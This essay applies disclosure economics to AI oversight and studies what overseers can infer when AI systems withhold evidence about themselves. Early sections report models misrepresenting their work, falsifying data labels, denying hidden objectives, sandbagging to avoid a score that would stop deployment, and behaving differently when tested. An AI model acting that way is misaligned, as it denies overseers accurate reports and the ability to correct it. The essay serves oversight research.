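Asking a system about itself is much easier than reading its weights, but the answer is cheap talk unless training or outside checks make it depend on the facts. The system may also lack accurate information about its own dispositions.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back. Across all nine, the correlation between what models predicted and what they did was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did slightly better, at 0.28. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower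 for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A model that doesn't mention a flaw may therefore not have detected it. The overseer shouldn't assume the model withheld evidence, but shouldn't take the omission as reassurance either.

Models are better placed to report what they have just done, and newer ones seem to do so more honestly. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false reports, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or failed to correct it. Questioning a model is least useful if it keeps giving false answers in the few cases where it has done something wrong.

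### Training models to confess

An admission is easier to believe than a denial. Wolitzky notes that when senders want to look better than they are, it seems natural for the receiver to believe one that confesses to being the lowest type. But a system at 0 gains nothing by confessing, so the confession is hard to get.

Training can give a model a motive to answer truthfully, or at least the habit of doing so. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective secret. When they questioned the model, it never admitted to the objective. They then trained it on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and said truthfully whether the answer was right. The examples didn't mention hidden objectives, yet the trained model admitted to them almost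 every time and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

Before this training, a denial was uninformative because the model denied having a hidden objective whether or not it had one. Li and colleagues' detection score of 0.98 out of 1 implies that, after the training, the model confessed in roughly 96% or 97% of the cases where it should have. If half of all systems had hidden objectives, a denial would lower the chance from 50% to between 3% and 4%. However, the experimenters had written these objectives into the model's instructions. A model might be less able to report a goal it acquired in training. The training also didn't stop the model from pursuing the hidden objectives.

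OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more direct method. After answering, the model writes a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. Training rewards this confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the original answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses.

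That figure is a share of all responses, so how much we can infer from silence also depends on how often the model misbehaved. The table assumes that the model never confesses to something it didn't do.

| Responses with misbehavior | Misbehavior left unconfessed | Chance that a response with no confession hides misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 8.1% |

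If the model misbehaves in half of its responses, the absence of a confession is very informative, because it lowers the chance of misbehavior from 50% to about 8%. If the model misbehaves in a tenth of its responses, the chance falls by only about half.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the method works because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task, and a false denial would fool the judge half the time. If the model can show how it cheated, and the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, then honesty earns more reward. In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its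 failures.

When the model failed to confess, OpenAI found that it was usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. That kind of silence is like the silence of Dye's manager who has no forecast. But results varied between tests, and on one for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about but not to what they didn't think to ask. Its silence on those other matters would be no more informative than before the training.

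The size of the reward for honesty also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input that made the program fail, and it earned a reward r only if a checker confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned b without any check, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct always received b. If the model's attempts to prove a bug succeed with probability p, honesty about a buggy program has the higher expected reward when p × r is greater than b. One coding model started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

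In seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with honesty collapsing. Honesty did collapse in most runs well below it, but survived in a few near the threshold because the model got better at finding proof during training. Rewarding "buggy" too much caused a different problem. When p × r was three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer that rewarded confessions too much might also get false ones, and the overseer would learn less from a confession.

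Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of a model whose honesty had collapsed on one set of logic puzzles. A simple statistical probe, which they had fitted before the training, could still read the right answer from that activity. The model still represented the right answers when it gave false verdicts, so an inspector with access to its internals could have recovered them.

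## When disclosure also harms a trustworthy system

An inspector who can read a model's internals may also find things that somebody could use against it, such as inputs that make it misbehave, its developer's trade secrets, or the worst terms it would accept in a negotiation. A system then has a reason to refuse inspection even if its x is high.

The harm that disclosure does to a trustworthy system resembles an ordinary disclosure cost, except that the receiver often decides whether to inflict it. An auditor's fee is due whatever the overseer does afterward, but an overseer that discovers a weakness can choose not to act on it. If the overseer could commit to that choice in advance, the harm would disappear.

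### A country with a weak point

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. Country A offers to divide some territory, and Country B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war gets all the territory, which is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by, say, 0.1. Only B knows whether its army is strong, in which case it wins with probability 0.7, or weak, in which case it wins with probability 0.3.

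A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it rejects any smaller offer. A weak B expects 0.2. If A offers 0.6, either type of B accepts, and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights and A gets only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When the chance that B is strong is q, the low offer gives A an average of 0.8 − 0.6q, which is more than the 0.4 from the high offer if q is below 2/3. So A makes the low offer unless it is fairly confident that B is strong, and a strong B responds by going to war. The war destroys 0.2 that the two countries could have shared.

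B could try to avoid the war by proving its strength, but only by letting in inspectors, who would also learn where the weak point in its defenses is. A already knows that the weak point is in one of two places, and it can make a sneak attack on either, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that if A attacks the right place, it gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2, and that if it attacks the wrong place, it loses more than 0.1. Without an inspection, A doesn't risk a guess. After an inspection, A raises its offer to 0.6 and then attacks, which leaves a strong B with 0.4, less than it would get by saying nothing and fighting.

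A weak B stays silent too, because inspection would cut its payoff from 0.2 to zero. A therefore learns nothing about B's strength from its silence. Assuming the worst wouldn't help A either, because A would still make the low offer and a strong B would still prefer war to inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton think that advanced AI systems may face the same problem. To prove its intentions, a system might have to share its source code, or all its weights if it is a neural network without cleanly separated modules. The receiver would then also get everything else in the code or weights, including anything exploitable.

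### Disclosure with conditions attached

The countries could avoid war through *conditional disclosure*, in which B discloses only if A is bound to use the information only in a stated way. Suppose A commits to giving B a share equal to B's chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. B then lets the inspectors in. A strong B gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak B gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

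| Arrangement | If B is strong | If B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, low offer | A 0.2, B 0.6 (war) | A 0.8, B 0.2 |
| Inspection with no promise | A 0.5, B 0.4 | A 0.9, B 0 |
| Inspection, A bound to offer B its chance of winning | A 0.3, B 0.7 | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| Inspection, A bound to offer B what war would give it | A 0.4, B 0.6 | A 0.8, B 0.2 |

Both the promise and the proof are necessary. If A promised 0.7 to any country that called itself strong, a weak B would say it was strong. Françoise Forges had earlier studied games in which players can make commitments but can't prove their types. In those games, an agreement has to be *incentive compatible*, which means that no type would gain by being mistaken for another. The agreement to give B its chance of winning fails that test, and works only because B has to prove its strength.

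DiGiovanni and Clifton represent such agreements with *devices*. After learning its type, each player submits a device that can read the other players' devices and determines, for the player, whom to disclose to and what action to take. A rule like "I disclose if you disclose" could leave two devices waiting for each other forever. The basic version avoids this by checking which device each of the other players submitted.

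In this equilibrium, each device discloses its owner's type to every player that submitted its agreed device, and to no one else. If every player complied, the devices carry out the agreed plan. If one player submitted something else, the other players' devices still share their owners' types with each other, but withhold them from that player and punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result describing every outcome that equilibrium can sustain. An outcome qualifies if it is feasible and *interim individually rational*. Feasible means that some joint plan would produce it. Interim individually rational means that each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least the payoff the others could hold it to if they pooled their information and acted together against it.

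This holds because a player that submits a different device gets punished whatever that device does, and by the second test, the punishment leaves the player no better off than the agreement would have. Conversely, if an outcome failed the second test, some type could do better by submitting a device that ignored the agreement and chose that type's best action.

The assumptions are demanding. The players must agree on how likely each type is, every device must be able to read the others, and nobody can override a device after submitting it. Disclosure must be verifiable, and a player must be able to disclose to some players but not others. The players also need a random signal that they all trust, although DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in the published version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), that a natural source of randomness would do.

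The theorem shows which outcomes the players could reach, but it doesn't determine which one they will. War, in the first row of the table, also passes both tests, so it is an equilibrium too. The countries may also disagree about which peaceful agreement to choose, because B prefers the one that gives it 0.7 or 0.3 and A prefers the one that gives B only 0.6 or 0.2. If only a quarter of countries like B are strong, A averages 0.6 under B's preferred agreement, less than the 0.65 it would average with no inspection. That agreement can still be an equilibrium, because if A refused it, B's device would reject every offer, and war would give A only 0.5 on average.

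### What a binding promise does to silence

Suppose that inspecting any system in the inspection example exposes a weakness, and that the overseer's use of that weakness lowers the system's payoff by 0.2. As with any fixed loss of 0.2 from disclosure, systems with quality below 0.4 stay silent, and the overseer values a silent system at 0.2. The best systems still disclose because, unlike a strong Country B, they gain a lot by proving their quality.

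If the overseer can bind itself not to exploit the weakness, every system discloses and silence is again worth 0. If the systems think the overseer has an even chance of breaking its promise, the expected harm from disclosure is 0.1 and silence is worth 0.1. So a refusal is stronger evidence against a system when the system has reason to believe the overseer's promise.

The promise should cover only the weakness. An overseer must remain free to give less authority to a system that turns out to have a low x, just as Country A remains free to offer less to a weak B. The promise also can't bind third parties, who could exploit the inspection results if they leak.

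### When partial disclosure is enough

B wouldn't need to attach conditions if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. The usual unraveling argument would then apply to B's strength, and A could make a suitable offer without knowing where the weak point is. DiGiovanni and Clifton summarize when players with commitment devices can reach an outcome that passes both of the folk theorem's tests.

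| Kind of disclosure | Players can disclose all or nothing | Players can also disclose part |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Always | Always |
| Unconditional | If everything unravels, or nobody would gain by passing for another type | If everything unravels, or nobody would gain by lying about what is still hidden after unraveling |

This is a reason to design AI systems that keep their values or commitments separate from their secrets, so that an inspector can read the values or commitments without seeing the secrets. But partial disclosure doesn't always work. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square mountain, and its warriors have camped somewhere on the slopes. The farther the camp is from the nearer of those two edges, the stronger the warriors are. An enemy that doesn't know where the camp is lands its troops at the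 average of the possible locations, and the villagers want the troops to land far from the village.

Some of the silent camps are near the left edge but high up, and others are near the bottom edge but far to the right. Their average location is farther from the village than any of them, so they all benefit from the confusion. If fighting costs each side 0.1, camps within 0.38 of either edge stay silent. They make up about 62% of possible locations, and they all end up in battle, even when both sides would have preferred a settlement. The villagers are free to reveal any part of the truth, but none of it would serve them better than silence.

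Conditional disclosure can also help the players at someone else's expense. Suppose two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's valuation of the prize is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a net gain of 0.32. If the firms disclose their valuations on the condition that the one with the lower valuation bids nothing and the other bids almost nothing, the same firm expects a net gain of nearly 0.64. Whoever collects the bids then receives almost nothing and would consider the arrangement collusion.

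### A program that discloses conditionally

Devices that recognize only one particular counterpart are fragile. If two companies wrote programs that behaved identically but differed by one character of code, each program would treat the other as a cheat. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to what its counterpart does instead of checking the counterpart's identity.

They build on an idea of Caspar Oesterheld's for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating its counterpart. Otherwise, it simulates its counterpart and copies what the counterpart does. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Each program in the chain then copies that cooperation.

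DiGiovanni and Clifton's program has one part that chooses an action and another that decides whether to disclose.

1. The action part runs the counterpart's disclosure part. If the counterpart wouldn't disclose, the program punishes it.
2. If the counterpart would disclose, then with probability ε the program carries out its side of the agreement without further checks.
3. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart's action part. It carries out its side of the agreement if the counterpart would do the same, and punishes it if not.
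4. The disclosure part discloses without checking with probability ε.
5. Otherwise, it discloses only if the counterpart would disclose to it and would act as the agreement requires.

All the programs at one level of simulation read the same random number, so they stop checking at the same time. They can't detect how many levels deep they are. A program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real interaction.

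Cooperating without checking leaves the program slightly exploitable. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. That limit is about 2% of the largest payoff if ε is 0.01 and 23% if ε is 0.1.

A small ε also makes the programs slow. The theorem guarantees that they finish, but its proof relies on the signal to stop checking coming up at two levels in a row. That takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 0.01, compared with 110 when ε is 0.1. The number of simulations grows exponentially with depth, so a practical version would have to reuse results.

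### Copies in a box

Another problem with the program is that if each player has to show its source code before they reach an agreement, the other can read its private information from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest either keeping the private information in a separate module or having the AI systems put copies of themselves in a secure box.

Inside the box, the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They work out what each side's device would do and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures to the original systems. If a copy tries to send out anything that another system's device refused to reveal, the box deletes everything inside it. The box makes no decisions about the bargain, so it isn't a mediator. In the war example, the copies would report B's strength and the agreed division, but not the location of the weak point.

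This depends on the box being very secure. The weak point is in one of two places, so one leaked yes-or-no answer would expose it. A copy might convey that answer through the wording or timing of a permitted report. The parties could reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand on a few fixed reports, such as "strong" and "weak". Each side must also trust whoever built the box and be sure that the other's copy matches the system that will run.

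A human overseer can't put a copy of itself in the box. It could send in an automated inspector that reports only x, but the AI system would also need assurance that the overseer wouldn't get the rest of the information another way. Laws or contracts could provide some assurance, though far less than the theorem assumes. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems today have the transparency and commitment their framework requires.

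### Why the necessary commitments may be missing

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would have these abilities. One post in that series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three reasons why they might not. Building more transparent successors could take so long that a system would fall behind its rivals. Early systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can scrutinize each other's inner workings. And some facts may be too complex to disclose. For example, finding out how willing a civilization is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do.

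Even with perfect commitment, the two sides could make incompatible commitments. Suppose B commits to disclose only in return for a share equal to its chance of winning, while A commits never to offer more than war would give B. A strong B then demands 0.7, A's limit is 0.6, and they go to war, although either agreement would have been better for A and no worse for B. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent that can commit more credibly may make more threats.

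Clifton reasons that agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to, since agents that can do so always have an efficient equilibrium available. This seems too strong, because the same post lists miscoordination and settling on a worse equilibrium among the possible causes of conflict, though Clifton considers the second unlikely. An AI system might therefore be able to accept a conditional offer but reject it to hold out for better terms.

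A promise that might not hold can still be worth accepting. Under the agreement that gives a strong B 0.7, B gains 0.1 over war and risks losing 0.2 to an attack. If A is certain to honor the division, B should disclose as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. Under the agreement that gives it only 0.6, B gains nothing, so even a small chance of an attack keeps it silent. A receiver that others don't fully trust must therefore offer better terms.

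### How much the programs must see of each other

Real systems will probably see only part of one another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it faces, instead of the opponent's code. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the programs achieve no outcomes beyond those of the ordinary game, so both sides defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

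Country A's promise is worthless for the same reason if the country can replace a device that spares the weak point with an identical-looking one that attacks it. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If others can observe a program only on test inputs, it can behave differently on all other inputs without anyone noticing. They point out that AI models that recognize when they are being tested raise this worry.

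Programs may not need full transparency to cooperate. In one set of experiments, eight simple programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and researchers varied the programs' caution and how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity their information removed. Caution was how likely a program had to think it was that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. At a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when information about behavior removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, 14% was enough, but programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

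These percentages depend on the programs chosen, and none of the programs had private information to protect. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. So the experiments give some reason to think imperfect transparency can support commitments, but they don't show how much of a real AI system the other side would have to see.

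### When the receiver takes all the gains

DiGiovanni and Clifton expect B to prove its strength if it is strong and has no weak point. With the numbers used here, however, B gains nothing by doing so, because A responds to the proof by offering exactly 0.6, which is what B would have expected from war. B would gain by disclosing only if A offered it a little more than the minimum it would accept.

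Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study this situation in general. Their main example is a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before a monopolist sets the price. If the buyer proves that it is worth 0.8, the monopolist charges 0.8 and the buyer gains nothing. No type of buyer does better by revealing itself, whereas in Grossman's and Milgrom's models any group of silent types includes one that would.

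Suppose a monopolist's product costs nothing to make and buyers' valuations are uniform between 0 and 1. If every buyer is silent, the monopolist's best price is 0.5, and buyers gain 0.125 on average. If every buyer reveals their exact valuation, they all gain zero. Buyers do better with vague evidence, where those with valuations above 0.5 prove only that they are above 0.5, those between 0.25 and 0.5 prove only that they are in that range, and so on down. The monopolist's best price for each range is then the bottom of that range, so everyone buys, and buyers gain about 0.167 on average.

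All three patterns are equilibria. Ali and colleagues consider the pairs of average payoffs that the parties could get if the sender committed in advance to how much the receiver would learn. They prove that, under three assumptions, for each such pair there is a disclosure equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to it. In this example, buyers could gain up to 0.25. The first assumption is that no type ever strictly gains by revealing itself fully. The second is that every message has a worst-case type, as in Hagenbach and colleagues' work. The third is a technical condition that rules out problems from small changes in belief.

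In this market, a buyer is worst off when the seller believes they would pay a lot, so a skeptical seller responds to an unexpected message by charging the highest price consistent with it. But this skepticism doesn't force buyers to reveal themselves, because they can't gain anything by doing so. Unraveling fails here because the seller has enough options to tailor the price to each buyer, whereas in the all-or-nothing access decision it failed because the overseer had too few.

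A developer that let an overseer inspect its system and finances might similarly reveal the strictest terms it could accept. An overseer free to set any terms could then impose those. Conditional disclosure would help here too, if the overseer first committed to leaving the developer some of the gains, as in the agreement that gives a strong B 0.7. Without that commitment, the developer might stay silent because it could accept stricter terms, regardless of how trustworthy its system is.

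### When the sender doesn't know what the audience wants

So far, the sender has known what the receiver would count as good news. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that a sender that dislikes risk may stay silent when it doesn't know this. Bond and Zeng's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives the example of a politician deciding whether to release old tax returns. Some voters might admire a high income as a sign of success, while others might prefer a low one because it would excuse the low taxes the politician is known to have paid.

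A developer could be in a similar position with a model's refusal rate. Suppose the rate v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A regulator would value the model at v because it wants more refusals, and customers would value it at 1 − v because they want fewer. The developer thinks it is equally likely to face either audience. If it discloses v, its expected payoff is 0.5 whatever v is, but the risk grows as v moves away from 0.5. At v = 0.9 it gets either 0.9 or 0.1, while at v = 0.5 it gets 0.5 for certain.

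If extreme models at both ends stay silent, both audiences expect a silent model to be about average. Suppose each audience offers 0.46, a little less than 0.5 because it dislikes the uncertainty, and the developer values a gamble at its average minus its variance. The developer then discloses only if v is between 0.3 and 0.7. Both audiences correctly infer that a silent model is extreme, but they can't tell in which direction.

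Both conditions are necessary. If the developer didn't mind risk, it would compare only average payoffs, and the types with the highest average would disclose first as usual. Bond and Zeng also find that silence becomes rarer when the audience is more risk-averse, because such an audience values a silent sender less.

As evidence, they cite findings that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked ones the most likely, and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. The silence of the best schools and restaurants fits the theory, but it's hard to think of an audience that would prefer a worse school or a dirtier kitchen. The theory seems more plausible for traits people disagree about, such as how often a model should refuse requests.

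A sender may also worry about what its choice of evidence suggests about its motives. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models agents who want to seem unbiased and so may withhold checkable facts that a biased agent would be keen to share. If the agents care enough about their reputation, the problem disappears when they can commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

### When modesty is a sign of strength

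The business schools and restaurants may instead have thought that advertising a good rating would make them look insecure. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows how this can happen when the evidence is coarse and the receiver has some information of its own.

Suppose a free certificate proves that a system's x is at least 0.4. The overseer also hears a good or bad rumor about each system, and the chance that the rumor is good equals x. If no system shows a certificate, the overseer estimates x at 2/3 after a good rumor and 1/3 after a bad one. A silent system can therefore expect an average estimate of 1/3 + x/3, which is 0.47 for a system at 0.4 and 0.63 for one at 0.9.

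If one system unexpectedly shows its certificate, the overseer may conclude that it only just qualified and grant it 0.4. Every qualifying system then does better by withholding its certificate, so universal silence is an equilibrium. The same is true for any pass mark s below 1/3 + s/3, that is, below 0.5.

The overseer has good reason to be suspicious of a system that shows its certificate, because the weakest qualifying systems have the most to gain by showing one. A system at 0.9 can count on a good rumor more than one at 0.4 can. Without the rumor, all qualifying systems would gain equally, so the overseer would have no reason to single out the weakest. It would value a certificate at 0.7, the average for qualifying systems, and they would all show one. Harbaugh and To find that even very weak private information is enough to reverse this result.

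In other cases, middling systems disclose and the best do not, which Harbaugh and To call *countersignaling*. If the chance of a good rumor is x³, so that rumors distinguish the best systems more reliably, there is an equilibrium in which systems with x between 0.4 and 0.87 show their certificates. Those with higher x stay silent and rely on their reputation, even though silence groups them with systems that failed.

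Full disclosure is also always an equilibrium, and which equilibrium prevails can depend on past behavior. In the original example, if only systems between 0.4 and 0.7 show certificates at first, the overseer thinks poorly of certificates and the better systems in that group stop showing them. Certificates then look even worse, and this continues until no system shows one. If systems up to 0.85 show them at first, the rest start showing them too.

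Harbaugh and To also collected data on academics with doctorates at 26 economics departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programs, 5% used a title such as "Dr." in their voicemail greeting and 1% used one on a course syllabus. At universities without them, 27% used a title in their greeting and 41% used one on a syllabus. Departmental custom could explain some of this difference, but the money or effort needed to use a title can't, since both are practically zero.

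Modesty is a poor excuse for refusing an inspection that would reveal x exactly, because a result of 0.9 leaves the overseer nothing to suspect. It better explains why a developer with a good reputation doesn't advertise that its system passed an easy test. The overseer can address this by raising the pass mark above 0.5 or adding a higher grade at 0.6. Either change makes disclosure the only equilibrium in the original example. The overseer can also require disclosure or have a third party publish the results, so that no system looks too eager to share them.

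## What people and language models infer from silence

Most of the results so far assume that the receiver works out which types would choose silence. A *credulous* receiver instead treats a silent sender as average. If only some receivers are credulous, unraveling still begins but stops early.

### When some overseers are credulous

Suppose that inspection is free, that every system could accept it, and that each system deals with many overseers. A share a of the overseers grant 0.5 to any silent system, and the rest reason correctly. If systems below t stay silent, the careful overseers grant them t/2. A system at the threshold must get the same average authority from silence as from disclosure, so

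t = a × 1/2 + (1 − a) × t/2,

which gives t = a/(1 + a). If half of the overseers are credulous, a third of the systems stay silent. The same formula applies to a system that faces a single overseer and thinks there is a chance a that this overseer is credulous.

| Credulous share (a) | Share of systems silent | Average x of silent systems | Expected loss of a credulous overseer | Expected loss of a careful overseer |
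|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.0007 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.042 | – |

Credulous overseers bear most of the loss, but they also leave careful ones slightly worse off. Careful overseers would learn every system's x if all overseers were careful, but if half are credulous, the careful half have to estimate x for a third of the systems.

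The formula is the same as the one for systems that may have no evidence, except that a replaces √q. So if one overseer in ten is credulous, the effect on the threshold is the same as if one system in a hundred had no evidence.

When disclosure is costly or some systems have no evidence, a rational overseer still values silent systems correctly on average. With credulous overseers, silent systems get an average grant of t, although their average x is only t/2. Senders can stay silent for many reasons, so their silence is weaker evidence of credulity than receivers overvaluing silent senders *as a group*.

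A receiver might also stop partway through the reasoning that reduces the value of silence from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125 and eventually to zero. In models of limited strategic thinking, some people do this.

### An experiment with secret numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the truth, and senders earned more when the guess was higher.

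Reporting was free, and receivers knew that every sender had seen the number, so they knew that a blank message was the sender's choice. In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they see a blank. Some groups got feedback after each round, including the true number, and others got none. Some people kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random.

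| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number withheld | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

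Unraveling mostly worked for the top three numbers but stalled at 2. A wholly credulous receiver would have guessed 3 when the sender was silent. Receivers guessed lower on average, so they treated silence as bad news, but not as bad enough. Without feedback, their average guess was about 40% of the way from the true average toward 3. The result would be the same if two in five receivers were credulous and the rest were exactly right. In the inspection example, 29% of systems would stay silent if two in five overseers were credulous.

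That calculation leaves out two other reasons for high guesses. Some receivers guessed wrongly even when the sender had reported the number, because the game confused them or because they wanted the sender to earn more. After allowing for both, Jin and colleagues could only estimate that receivers in the fixed-role groups gave credulous beliefs a weight between 4% and 59%. But confusion and generosity alone did not come close to explaining the guesses. Most receivers seemed either almost fully credulous or hardly credulous at all, which fits the formula above, which divides receivers into two groups.

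The senders understood their situation much better. Those with fixed roles estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, and the actual average was 2.24. Given such guesses, a sender with a 2 does slightly better by hiding it, so hiding it was a sensible response to the receivers' mistake. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported a 2. In the fixed-role groups they put it at 27%, but it was 42%. The more often senders hide middling numbers, the higher a receiver should guess after silence, so this error makes high guesses look reasonable.

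Repeated feedback eventually corrected the mistake. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback still guessed 2.18 on average, when the true average was 1.59.

Other remedies did little. Switching between roles did not make receivers more skeptical, even though they had hidden low numbers as senders. When receivers replayed an earlier decision for ten times the money, they lost about the same percentage of what they could have earned. Jin and colleagues also showed some people how often senders in their session had reported each number, which was enough to work out the average withheld number, but these people's guesses did not improve over the next five rounds. The mistake also appeared with numbers from 1 to 10, where receivers' average guess was 3.42 and the true average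 was 2.62.

These results suggest that general statistics about silent systems might not be enough to correct a credulous overseer. In the experiment, learning the truth about each silent sender immediately after guessing helped. An overseer of AI systems may rarely get such feedback, especially if an untrustworthy system behaves well most of the time. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction between products. Buyers soon discover whether a cereal is crunchy, but they may never learn how clean a restaurant's kitchen was.

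### Silence in markets

In a market, people may also fail to notice silence, as when a shopper never wonders why a bottle has no label. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review psychological research showing that people usually pay less attention to missing information than to information they can see, even when both are equally informative. Receivers in the experiment couldn't make this mistake, because the instructions explained what a blank message meant.

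Before a US law required nutrition labels on most foods, salad dressing makers could choose whether to use them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found that before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels.

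Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to inattention, and Mathios notes that credible, low-cost ways to disclose were available, which counts against cost as the main explanation. But sales of the fattiest dressings could have fallen even if buyers were rational and a small cost had deterred some makers from labeling. Buyers would have treated every unlabeled dressing as average for the unlabeled group, so when the law made their fat content known, the fattiest would have lost sales and the leanest in the group would have gained. A fall in sales for the whole group would be stronger evidence of credulity.

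Studios usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes withhold a film until it opens. Rational audiences should infer that a withheld film is probably bad. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld films, as a group, earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than films shown to critics in advance, controlling for quality and other factors.

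If audiences valued withheld films correctly on average, there should be no such premium, even if showing films to critics were costly. A companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), reports other signs that audiences were credulous. Withheld films had an average critics' score of about 30 out of 100. Viewers rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films shown to critics in advance, which suggests disappointment. The premium was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews were out.

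The studios chose which films to withhold, so they may have picked those that would do well without reviews, such as an awful film with an unusually good trailer. Brown and colleagues tested this using marketing budgets and found that withheld films with expensive marketing did worse than their other data would predict. They still caution that the premium may not be causal. It was clear only in the second half of their period. Studios withheld about 6% of films from 2000 to 2005 and 18% from 2006 to 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated their audiences and then learned faster than the audiences did.

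Since 2011, inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, have asked restaurant managers before each unannounced routine inspection whether they want a letter grade for hygiene published online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) analyzed about 65,000 inspections and found that managers agreed in 58% of them. The rate was 66% for restaurants that earned an A, 49% for a B, and 30% for a C or D. Managers couldn't know their grade in advance, but they could often predict it, because 73% of restaurants with an A got another at the next inspection.

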